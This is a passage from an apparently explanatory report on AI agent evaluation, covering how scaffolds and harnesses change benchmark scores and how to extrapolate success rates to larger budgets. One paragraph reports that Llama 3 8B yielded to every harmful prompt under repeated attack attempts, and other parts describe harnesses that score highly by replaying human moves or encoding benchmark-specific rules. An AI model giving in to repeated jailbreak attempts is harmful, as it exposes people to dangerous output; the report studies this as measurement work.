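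A more expensive scaffold does not always perform better. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code passed 41 of 90 runs and OpenCode passed 36, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, but Claude Code cost about three times as much per solved task.

### METR's comparisons

METR (2024) ran an early test of how much scaffolding adds, using GPT-4 on 195 tasks that nobody had used to develop the agents. In a basic scaffold, GPT-4 without post-training succeeded 5 per cent of the time. OpenAI's post-training raised that to 30 per cent. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the model propose eight actions at each step while a second model picked the best. Success rose to 38 per cent, but the gain was not statistically significant.

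Post-training changes the weights, so only the last 8 points bear on whether the same model could do more with extra inference or better scaffolding, and even those came partly from a newly trained model that picked the actions. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so changing the scaffold was apparently more likely to reduce performance than improve it.

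In February 2026, METR compared its default scaffolds with ones that developers sell by estimating the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. The default for Opus 4.5 was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. The default for GPT-5 was Triframe, which prompts the model for advice before each action, then has it generate several possible actions and rate them.

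METR resampled its data to see how often each scaffold did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 per cent of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 per cent, which favours Triframe, but not significantly. Each model had the same token budget in both scaffolds. Opus 4.5 still seemed to be improving in Claude Code at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million, and the estimated horizon barely changed.

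The note is good evidence that neither product has a very large advantage on METR's tasks. It doesn't show that the scaffolds are equally good, because time horizon estimates are imprecise enough to miss a moderate gain. METR thinks small changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, could make the commercial scaffolds moderately better. It also used the general version of GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which may work better with Codex, though METR doubts that switching models would more than double the time horizon.

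In April 2026, critics complained that METR was underestimating current AI because it didn't test models in Claude Code or Codex. They argued that much of the progress programmers had noticed during 2025 came from these scaffolds. A METR researcher replied that METR had tested both, and the critics corrected their post, although they still found the result surprising.

METR's explanation is that people mostly use these products interactively, checking the agent's work along the way, whereas METR's tasks have no human user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to accept. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, realised the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A user could have corrected either mistake. Programmers' experience is therefore evidence of what a person and an agent can do together, which METR's test does not measure.

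### Three scaffolds and five models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026) found much larger effects. Starace tested five models on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted each question three times in each of three scaffolds. The first was ReAct. The second had a planner, an actor that carried out the plan and a rater that could send the work back. The third wrote a plan and then carried it out, with no rater. Starace registered the hypotheses before collecting the data.

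The table shows accuracy on the 86 harder questions, calculated from Starace's counts. It leaves out attempts that ended because of a fault in Anthropic's service.

| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
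| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The largest gap, 28 points for Opus 4.7, is probably too high. The fault occurred only in the two scaffolds with planning, when compaction had removed earlier web links from the history. The lost attempts were therefore probably long ones on difficult questions, and excluding them inflates those scaffolds' scores. Counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points, which is probably too low.

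Something other than planning may explain the whole gap. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so comparisons with ReAct mix the effects of tools and structure. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning modes, and a written plan may help less when a model already reasons at length before acting. Extra computation is unlikely to explain the gap, since ReAct used the most output tokens and made the most tool calls.

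The two planning scaffolds had the same tools, so they give a cleaner comparison. Which one worked better depended on the model. Removing the rater lowered Haiku's score by about 26 points and raised Gemini's by 11. Haiku's drop is still 20 points if every lost attempt counts as a failure.

### Scaffold effects on a public leaderboard

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which lists the accuracy and cost of 18 models on several benchmarks. For most benchmarks, they compared a general scaffold with one made for that benchmark. On CORE-Bench Hard, changing the scaffold sometimes gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. On ScienceAgentBench, the specialised scaffold improved accuracy and lowered cost for all the models. On GAIA, it helped some models and harmed others, and two models had only a 58 per cent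 chance of keeping their relative ranking when the scaffold changed.

Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in scores than models do, after allowing for the benchmark and the cost. Stronger models usually cost more, so allowing for cost removes part of the difference between models, and the result doesn't show that scaffolds matter more than models in general. They note that the results depend on the general scaffold they used as a baseline, and that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

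### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. METR compared the commercial products with scaffolds it had used for many evaluations, and preliminary results suggested that it had paired each model with the better of its two scaffolds. A weaker baseline leaves more room for improvement. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5, one of the models METR tested, scored 45.9 per cent on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can create an even larger gap. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal connection and 73.4 per cent with a full one.

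The tasks also differ. GAIA questions often require finding something on the web, so the result can depend on the search tool. A capable model can do most programming from a command line, which every scaffold in these coding studies provides.

Newer models often gain less from better scaffolding. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores on software tasks. Across scaffolds, these range from 23.2 to 38.8 per cent for GPT-4o and from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2 to 77.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together. In *Task-CoEvolve* (2026), ten rounds of automated tuning did not improve the results of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which already solved 70.8 per cent of the tasks in a standard scaffold. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but Opus 4.7 had the largest gap of all on the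 harder questions.

A model may also work best in the scaffold its developer trained it with. Liu and Han cite work in which models fine-tuned on runs from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower in another. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic benefits from training Claude inside Claude Code, but they have no direct evidence. Other tests find little or no general advantage. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two scaffolds on 391 of Liu and Han's tasks, and no higher on the 45 hard ones. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) asked models to improve scaffolds and compared each developer's own scaffold with a shared one. Models did better in the developer's scaffold in 9 comparisons and worse in 11, although on GAIA two GPT models did much better in Codex.

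Some reported differences are also larger than the real ones, because studies often report the gap between the best and worst of many scaffolds. In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds, once each, on 274 office and software tasks. About 26 per cent of runs met every requirement. If the seven scaffolds were equally good, chance alone could produce an average gap of as much as 7 points between the best and the worst. The 13.5-point gap they found for GLM-5.3 is therefore probably real but overstated. When they chose a scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and tested the choice on others, the share of runs that met every requirement rose by less than 3 points.

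### A gain on one model may not carry over

Suppose the hypothetical evaluator builds a viewer that shows whole files. The evaluator tests the original model, now called A, and its successor, B, on 40 new programming tasks, using both the new viewer and the old one. Each model runs each task five times with each viewer, under the old limit of 2 million tokens. The results are invented.

| Model | Old viewer | Old viewer, repeated | Whole-file viewer |
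|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 of 200 (21%) | 46 of 200 (23%) | 66 of 200 (33%) |
| B | 90 of 200 (45%) | 86 of 200 (43%) | 86 of 200 (43%) |

Averaging the two sets of runs with the old viewer gives 22 per cent for A and 44 per cent for B. The new viewer therefore adds 11 points for A and takes 1 point from B, which is less than B's score moved when nothing changed. The difference between the two effects is the interaction:

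$$\big[s(A,\text{new})-s(A,\text{old})\big]-\big[s(B,\text{new})-s(B,\text{old})\big] = 11-(-1) = 12 \text{ points}.$$

The average effect of 5 points describes neither model, because the new viewer fixes a failure that only Model A had. In the transcripts, A relies on what the viewer shows even when a file is incomplete, while B prints the missing lines from the command line.

An evaluator who had tested only A might have predicted that a better viewer would add about 11 points to B. That prediction assumes the viewer helps both models equally (an interaction of zero), but real models often respond differently to the same change. Starace's statistical test rejected the assumption that scaffolds affect all five models equally. In Liu and Han's study, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent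 on the 45 hard tasks, but less than 2 points above it on the larger set.

Liu and Han traced much of the Qwen deficit to long replies. When a reply reached the output limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Thirty-four of OpenCode's runs ended at the limit, and 33 of those failed. Raising the limit on the affected tasks increased passes from 86 to 99 out of 146, although that gain could be due to chance. A model whose replies stay under the limit would gain nothing from this change. Before extending a claim to a new model, an evaluator can check that model's transcripts for the failure the change is meant to remove. Even if the failure is there, the evaluator still needs to run the new model with the change, because it may then fail the task for another reason.

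A null result for one model doesn't necessarily hold for another either. Testing only B would have missed a real gain for A. METR expects choosing between its scaffolds and commercial ones to matter little for other recent models too, but it bases this on several tests since April 2025, including earlier ones with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Results from several models support a prediction better than results from one, though a developer could still train its next model to depend much more on the developer's own scaffold.

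## Deciding whether the gain shows the model's ability

In the invented evaluation, a viewer that shows whole files raised Model A's success rate from 22 to 33 per cent. The viewer showed A the faulty lines, but A still had to find the fault and repair it. Suppose the evaluator replaces the viewer with a debugging assistant, built by a stronger model, that locates the fault and proposes a correction, and A's rate rises to 60 per cent. The company gets more repairs in both cases, but the larger gain may come mostly from the assistant rather than from A's ability.

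Scaffolds offer roughly five kinds of help, and many scaffolds combine several.

| What the scaffold adds | What a gain can show about the model | What it can show about the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Memory that the old scaffold discarded | It can do the task when it keeps what it has seen and worked out | It can do tasks that outlast the context window |
| A general tool, such as a Python interpreter | It can do the task by using the tool | The model and the tool can do the task together |
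| A search procedure | It can suggest or judge single steps | It can find whole solutions |
| A checker | Some of its attempts are right | It can deliver a right answer, if users also have the checker |
| Knowledge of the task | It can follow the instructions, if the scaffold needs a model at all | It can do the tasks that the knowledge covers |

### Restoring lost memory

The case for crediting the model with a gain is strongest when the scaffold only returns what the model has already seen or written. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) measured how much losing memory can hurt performance. In short artificial episodes, a small OpenAI model called gpt-6-luna saw a fact early and later needed it to choose among ten options. With the full history, it was right in all 200 episodes. When the scaffold kept only recent turns, it was right in 7.5 per cent, about as often as by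 guessing. In another version of the test, the model could look the fact up again, and it did so and was right every time.

Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same pattern, except that it gave no answer when it had lost the fact. Both models could use the fact when they had it, so their low scores measured the scaffold's memory.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions, and the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the player's efficiency with a human baseline, so a score of 60 per cent does not mean that the player solved 60 per cent of the games. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched the model. The report gives Astra's results on non-public games in two harnesses.

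| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The Standard harness sends the model a text record of its observations and its visible replies. It leaves out the model's private reasoning and drops the oldest turns when the record grows too long. The prompt invites the model to write down anything worth keeping. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. These features preserve the private reasoning between requests and compact a long history instead of dropping the oldest turns.

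The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter ranges from 36 points at the maximum setting to more than 80 at the low one, and the Provider Adapter runs cost 34 to 60 per cent less. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter. If that setting leaves no private reasoning to preserve, something else must explain the 61.5-point gap there, most likely compaction. Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low effort, perhaps because it then reasoned in its visible replies, which that harness keeps.

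Lencevicius tested the components separately with another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four games where the two harnesses scored 63 points apart. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them, while still inviting the model to take notes, closed 86 per cent of the gap without restoring private reasoning. Summaries without the invitation closed 43 per cent, and restoring the reasoning then closed the rest. Notes and preserved reasoning seem to serve partly the same purpose, but each set-up was run only once per game.

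Weeks before Astra's launch, OpenAI had blamed the harness for an earlier model's low score on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games once it kept its reasoning and used compaction. OpenAI recommends that evaluations let its models see their past reasoning, because it trains and deploys them that way. When it launched Astra, OpenAI presented the 99.9 per cent score as the model reaching the benchmark's ceiling.

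According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface when each has to decide for itself what to write down, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the context management its provider built for it. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should manage with the Standard harness. It now reports both scores and says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

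I think the result supports the claim that Astra, with its weights unchanged, can play these games at least as efficiently as people do if it keeps its own reasoning and a summary of its history. Human players also keep their memories from one move to the next. As described, the Provider Adapter supplies no facts about the games, although ARC Prize can't read the reasoning state that the adapter preserves. Sol's 38.3 per cent is further evidence that the harness does not play the games by itself. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI ran Sol in its own version of the harness and on the public games, which are harder.

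The 62.7 per cent is still informative. Astra could have written anything in its notes, so its lower score partly reflects a weakness in choosing what to keep. Someone who counts that choice as part of the task should use the Standard score.

Neither reading justifies comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, a comparison that spread after the launch. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and that TNW made the same mistake in its own coverage. The like-for-like figures are 62.7 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol.

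### A tool the model has to use

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox for running code. Astra wrote its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to navigate, then one to fight and one to predict the patrols. Because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

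That caution is right for a comparison with people. In an extension claim, we should credit Astra for the programs, because it wrote them, but also state that it needed somewhere to run them. PRO-LONG also keeps a complete record of the game, so a gain with it may come partly from better memory.

A score alone can't show which kind of help a model received. TNW reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level. That result describes the model and harness together, so drawing a conclusion about Opus 5 itself would require knowing what Nvidia put in the harness.

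### When the scaffold runs the search

Some scaffolds keep track of the overall search and ask the model about only one step at a time. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) built one for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target. It runs A*, a standard search algorithm, and the model only picks the two most promising moves at each step. The system solved 98 to 99 per cent of the puzzles, but A* can solve them without any model, so the high score is not evidence that the model can solve Sokoban. The model's advice made the record of the search about 36 per cent shorter.

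Gai and colleagues also prove that a search scaffold can compute something the model alone cannot. The task is to decide whether a route leads from one given point to another in a network of *N* points joined by one-way links. A scaffold can do this by breadth-first search, in which it queries the model for the points that the starting point links to, does the same for each of those, and keeps a list of visited points. This takes at most *N*² queries, each of which only requires looking up a single link.

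Without the scaffold, the model has to answer from the whole network. Language models usually have a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, everything such a model can compute in one pass lies in a class called TC⁰, which covers circuits of fixed depth and moderate size. A short chain of thought doesn't take the model out of this class. If *n* is the size of the input, the model has |Σ| possible tokens, and the chain has *c* log₂(*n*+1) of them for some constant *c*, then the number of possible chains is

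$$|\Sigma|^{c\log_2(n+1)} = (n+1)^{c\log_2|\Sigma|}.$$

This number grows only as a power of *n*, so a single circuit of moderate size could check every possible chain at once.

Finding a route is at least as hard as any problem in NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with very little memory. If a model with a short chain of thought could always find the answer, all of NL would lie inside TC⁰. The theorem assumes that some problems in NL lie outside TC⁰, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

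The chains that the theorem counts as short are very short. A network of 1,000 points has a table of a million possible links, and the logarithm of a million is about 20. The theorem therefore does not cover agents that write thousands or millions of tokens, and a long enough chain can carry out the search itself. The theorem also rules out only a model that is right about every network, so a model could still be right about most of them.

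Gai and colleagues trained small models on transcripts of the scaffold's work to test whether the models could do the search themselves. Models of the same size as the one in the scaffold always fell short, even with more data or longer training. Larger models narrowed the gap, and on one version of Sokoban they outperformed the scaffolded system, though none matched A*. A simpler scaffold was also easier to imitate.

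These results concern what training can transfer, but they also matter for claims that a model could do more with extra inference or better scaffolding. A gain from a search scaffold doesn't necessarily show an ability that the model could have used in a short answer. To test a claim that the model can search, the evaluator should give it a large inference budget or a command line and let it organise the search itself.

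### When something else checks the work

In another experiment by Gai and colleagues, small models simplified arithmetic expressions that take 20 steps to work out. The scaffold had the model propose 16 versions of the next step, and an oracle that knew the correct working accepted a valid one. Accuracy stayed high even for models trained to write out only the first few steps. Without the scaffold, those models did far worse, and only models trained on 19 or 20 steps matched the scaffolded score.

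The gain shows that a valid next step was usually among the 16 proposals, but not that the model could choose it. People could use the system only on expressions whose working they already knew.

One test on competition mathematics used no outside checker. A small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote several solutions and then combined them into new ones. It solved about 31 per cent of problems alone and 43.6 per cent with 85 calls. The scaffold only chose which solutions to combine, and the model wrote all the mathematics. Compared with a gain that depends on an outside checker, this is much better evidence that the model could do more with extra inference.

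### Knowledge from a stronger model

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, had strong models write scaffolds for weaker ones, which were tested on four benchmarks about what the characters in a story believe or want. Each strong model saw 5 per cent of the questions, with answers, and could revise its scaffold before the full test. GPT-5.4-mini's average score was 0.49 without a scaffold, 0.76 across 57 scaffolded runs, and 0.91 in the best run.

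On the BigToM benchmark, the answer usually depends on whether a character noticed a change, and the wording often reveals whether they did. Scaffold builders turned that pattern into rules. GPT-5.4-mini had scored 0.50 on these two-option questions, no better than guessing, and the score rose to 1.00 with scaffolds written by GPT-5.5. In the runs that recorded where each answer came from, code and rules supplied about 94 per cent of the BigToM answers. In one run, code and rules supplied essentially all the answers on all four benchmarks, and the resulting score of 0.88 was still credited to GPT-5.4-mini.

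Qian and colleagues suggest that scaffolds mainly recover abilities that the weaker model has but doesn't use reliably, because gains were largest where the model had the most room to improve. That pattern is weak evidence, because it could appear even if the model contributed nothing. If a scaffold's rules score *R* whatever the model does, and the model alone scores *b*, the gain is *R* − *b*, which is largest where *b* is lowest.

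They don't regard these rules as cheating, since finding them is part of the builder's skill, and they propose using such scores to measure the builder. GPT-5.4-mini's average score also rose, to between 0.66 and 0.71, when it built its own scaffold. Its scaffolds scored 0.98 on BigToM, so it could find the pattern itself. This shows that GPT-5.4-mini can study labelled examples and write a useful program, which is a different ability from reasoning about beliefs.

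### Tests that separate the cases

An evaluator can remove one component of the scaffold and run the tasks again. If the gain disappears, the component was necessary for it, but this doesn't show whether the component helped the model or did the work in its place. A small drop can understate the component's contribution, because another component may compensate for its loss, as notes partly did for preserved reasoning in the tests with Gemini.

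You can often learn more by putting a much weaker model in the same scaffold. In the invented evaluation, Model C is far weaker than Model A. "No model" means submitting the debugging assistant's first proposal unchanged.

| | Old viewer | Whole-file viewer | Debugging assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 22% | 33% | 60% |
| Model C | 2% | 3% | 56% |
| No model | – | – | 55% |

The whole-file viewer helps A much more than C, so the gain depends on something A can do. With the assistant, almost any model would score between 55 and 60 per cent, so A's gain of 38 points is little evidence of A's own ability.

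A low score from the weaker model is harder to interpret, because that model may be unable to operate the scaffold. In *Continual-ARC* (2026), an untrained Qwen model solved 31 of 100 held-out puzzles in a plain loop but only 18 in a more elaborate harness. Guidance from a stronger model recovered part of the loss. The evaluator should therefore read some of the weaker model's transcripts before attributing the gain to the stronger model's ability.

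If a scaffold contains answers or strategies for the old tasks, testing it on new ones can reveal this. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that with a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and zero on an unfamiliar one. The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a harness that scores 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying human moves.

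Scaffolds that models write for themselves can have the same weakness. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), models built a harness for ARC-AGI-3 and revised it twice using five development games. The gains were larger on those games than on held-out ones.

Held-out questions can share the flaw, though, as LiveMath's did, and the BigToM rules worked on more than a thousand questions the builders had never seen. To test whether the model can reason about beliefs, the evaluator would need stories whose wording doesn't give away the answer.

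The evaluator can also count the hints in the scaffold, meaning everything in it that is true of these tasks but not of tasks in general. A list of the faults common in this benchmark is a hint, and so is a rule that answers one type of question, but an instruction to test every repair is general advice. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, even a person's choice of which tools to include can raise scores on that benchmark without helping elsewhere. The evaluator can then delete the hints and rerun the tasks. The evaluator should also report how many answers came from code without any call to the model.

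### Whether attribution matters

One view is that only the whole system's performance matters for risk, because a company whose network an AI agent has broken into doesn't care which component found the way in. On this view, evaluators should test the strongest system that an attacker could assemble. Such a test shows what someone can do with the system now, as long as the attacker can get the scaffold and the test tasks resemble the real targets. The choice of tasks matters because Opus 4.6 with its hand-crafted harness would look formidable to an evaluator who tested it only on the familiar game.

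Knowing whether a gain comes from the model or the scaffold helps with predicting performance and comparing models. A score that comes from rules about the old tasks is a poor guide to how the model will do on other tasks, or to what will happen when its successor replaces it in the scaffold. Finding out which of two models is better requires testing both under the same conditions, or each in the best scaffold available for it. The comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent used neither method.

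Attribution also matters for risk when choosing a safeguard. If Model C does almost as well as Model A with the debugging assistant, withholding A achieves little, and the safeguard needs to control access to the assistant. By contrast, TNW notes that Astra's Provider Adapter relies on documented features that any developer can call, so a safeguard would have to restrict access to Astra itself.

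## Projecting beyond the largest budget tested

With 50 million tokens per run, the invented model passed 33 per cent of its runs, and its pass rate was still rising with the token budget. A developer worried about well-funded attackers might ask how often it would pass with 500 million. The evaluator can either pay for much longer runs or extrapolate from the existing results.

Evaluators have a reason to extend the curve because long runs are expensive. In March 2026, AISI wrote that evaluators may need ways to estimate long-run performance from shorter, cheaper runs, for example by extrapolating from success curves. In July, AISI said it was developing such forecasts, but it didn't describe its methods and still listed whether the forecasts can work as an open question. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that a model has stopped solving new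 tasks. An evaluator who could test at such a budget would have much less need to project performance beyond it.

Any projection assumes that whatever raised the score within the tested range will keep raising it at larger budgets, and the curve alone cannot show whether it will.

### What a straight line implies

The simplest projection is log-linear, which means that every doubling of the budget adds the same number of percentage points. If *s*(*t*₀) is the success rate at a tested budget *t*₀, and *d* is the gain per doubling, then

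$$s(t) = s(t_0) + d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right).$$

AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per cent at 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.64 doublings (log₂ 25), so the success rate would rise by an average of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling.

A straight line on such a chart means that the computation required rises exponentially, although it looks like steady progress. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* makes this point about the chart OpenAI used to introduce its reasoning model o1, where each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplies the computation by the same factor. In AISI's example, going from 30 to 60 per cent would take about 2.4 billion tokens per run, and reaching 90 per cent would take about 113 billion. If the cost rose in proportion to the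 number of tokens, from AISI's average of about $10 at 50 million, a run would cost about $480 at 60 per cent and $23,000 at 90 per cent.

The line also gives impossible success rates if extended far enough, falling below zero at about 1 million tokens and passing 100 per cent at about 410 billion. A log-linear fit can therefore describe only the middle of a success curve, and the evaluator has to judge how far that middle extends.

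### A curve that is about to level off

Two points cannot settle that question. The following curve, with *t* in millions of tokens, also passes through 5 per cent at 2 million and 30 per cent at 50 million, but it never rises above 35 per cent:

$$s(t) = \frac{35\%}{1+(10/t)^{1.113}}.$$

| Tokens per run | Straight line | Levelling curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 17.5% |
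| 25 million | 24.6% | 25.7% |
| 50 million | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 500 million | 47.9% | 34.6% |
| 5 billion | 65.8% | 35.0% |

Between 2 and 50 million tokens, the two curves stay within 1.1 percentage points of each other. With 200 runs, a success rate near 25 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points, so an evaluator would have little chance of telling the curves apart. At 500 million tokens, they differ by 13 points.

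The two curves imply different sets of tasks. The straight line requires the token counts needed for success to be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each doubling of the budget adds the same number of successes. AISI explains smooth benchmark curves in a similar way, with each larger budget allowing the model to complete some more demanding tasks. The levelling curve could come from a set in which the model always succeeds on 35 per cent of tasks if it has enough tokens, with half of these needing fewer than 10 million, and fails on the other 65 per cent at any budget. The average would still rise smoothly, because the tasks the model can complete need such different numbers of tokens.

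Plotting each task separately helps, but a task that needs 200 million tokens looks the same at 50 million as one the model can never do, because both show only failures. The evaluator has to read the transcripts to see whether the model was still making progress when it ran out of tokens.

Averages over models can hide a similar change. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied two benchmarks, AutoLab and EdgeBench, in which agents work on improving a solution to a research or engineering problem over a long run. From the first interval measured to the last, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9, while the share of models that improved on a given task during an interval fell from 83 to 48 per cent.

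### Forecasting the result of more attempts

Researchers understand projection best for repeated independent attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, the chance that it fails *k* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. But *Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown and colleagues, found that the unsolved share of a whole benchmark often shrinks much more slowly, as a power of *k*. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), set out to explain this difference.

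This happens because problems differ in difficulty. If every problem had a success probability of one half, the unsolved share would halve with each attempt and be about 0.1 per cent after ten. If the probabilities were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unsolved share after *k* attempts would be 1/(*k* + 1), or about 9 per cent after ten. The easy problems would be solved early, and most of those left would have a very low success probability.

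Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. If the density of problems with success probability *p* behaves like *Cp*ᵇ⁻¹ when *p* is close to zero, then for large *k* the unsolved share is approximately

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,C\,p^{\,b-1}\,dp \;\approx\; C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b},$$

where Γ(*b*) is a constant that depends only on *b*. They also prove the converse, under mild conditions: a power law in the average requires this pile-up of very hard problems. One model in their data lacked it. Llama 3 8B Instruct gave in to every harmful prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no hard remainder to slow the curve, and the attackers' success rate rose faster than a power law.

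Schaeffer and colleagues therefore forecast by estimating how success probabilities are spread across problems and calculating the average from that. In simulated data where the true exponent *b* was known, their method's error in *b* was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the average. Their method needed 100 to 10,000 times less computation than the line fit to reach the same accuracy.

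Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why fitting a line to the average works badly. The points on the curve are not independent, because they all come from the same samples, and some are much noisier than others. The early part of a curve can also follow a different trend from the rest. For example, suppose the unsolved share after *k* attempts is 0.8/*k* + 0.1/*k*⁰·¹. It falls from 90 per cent after one attempt to 16 per cent after ten. A power law through those two points predicts that 0.5 per cent will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 5 per cent, because the first term dominates early on and hides the slower decline of the second.

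For their own method, Kazdan and colleagues assume that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. They also give the hardest problems a larger share of the samples, since easy ones contribute little to a forecast for large *k*. They tested the method by comparing forecasts with results from 10,000 withheld samples per problem. It did at least as well as earlier methods for every model, sampling budget and value of *k* they tried.

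Both methods are weakest on problems that the model has never solved. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a problem, its success probability could be as high as 3 per cent or so low that no realistic number of attempts would help. Schaeffer and colleagues count how many problems fall into this unmeasurable range and choose a distribution with the same share there, but the chosen formula, not data, determines how the problems are spread within the range. Kazdan and colleagues assume that every problem has a success probability above zero, and with a beta distribution the forecast always approaches 100 per cent as attempts increase. In the invented evaluation, the 25 tasks that the model has never solved would contribute most of that predicted growth, although they provide the least evidence for it.

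### Forecasting the result of longer runs

A long run is harder to forecast than a series of independent attempts, because the model can build on its earlier work. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which one attempt uses information from another. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (Hasan, Jain and Samin, 2026) addresses that case by separating two stages of a mathematical proof: finding a workable strategy (discovery) and turning it into a complete proof (execution).

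They divide a run into blocks of 200,000 output tokens. Let α be the probability of finding a strategy in a given block if the model hasn't found one already, and let ε(ℓ) be the probability of finishing the proof within ℓ blocks, counting the one in which the model found the strategy. The probability of a complete proof within *K* blocks is then

$$s(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha(1-\alpha)^{k-1}\,\varepsilon(K-k+1).$$

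Suppose two models each solve 20 per cent of problems in one block. The first finds a strategy 20 per cent of the time and always finishes the proof in the same block. The second finds a strategy 80 per cent of the time, but finishes in the same block in only a quarter of those cases and otherwise needs one more block. A forecast based only on one-block results would be the same for both models, but after two blocks the first has solved 36 per cent of problems and the second 84 per cent.

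Hasan and colleagues measured execution by giving models a correct strategy in at most 25 words and recording how many blocks they took to finish the proof. They then used these results and some one-block runs to forecast unaided runs of up to eight blocks, on 57 olympiad problems with three runs each. For GPT-5.5, treating each block as a fresh attempt gave a typical error of 2.4 solved runs out of 171, and adding the execution data raised the error to 3.7. GPT-5.5 finished 162 of the 171 proofs in the first block when it had the strategy, so there was little execution delay to account for. For Claude Opus 4.8, the execution data reduced the error from 7.2 runs to 2.9.

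A forecasting method that works for one model can therefore fail for another. The better method also requires a known solution, and it extrapolated only eightfold beyond the short runs. In the invented evaluation, the test writers know the correct repairs, so the evaluator could tell the model where each fault is and count the tokens it uses to fix it. If the model finishes quickly with that help, its long runs probably fail because it doesn't find the fault.

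### Large budgets on two simulated networks

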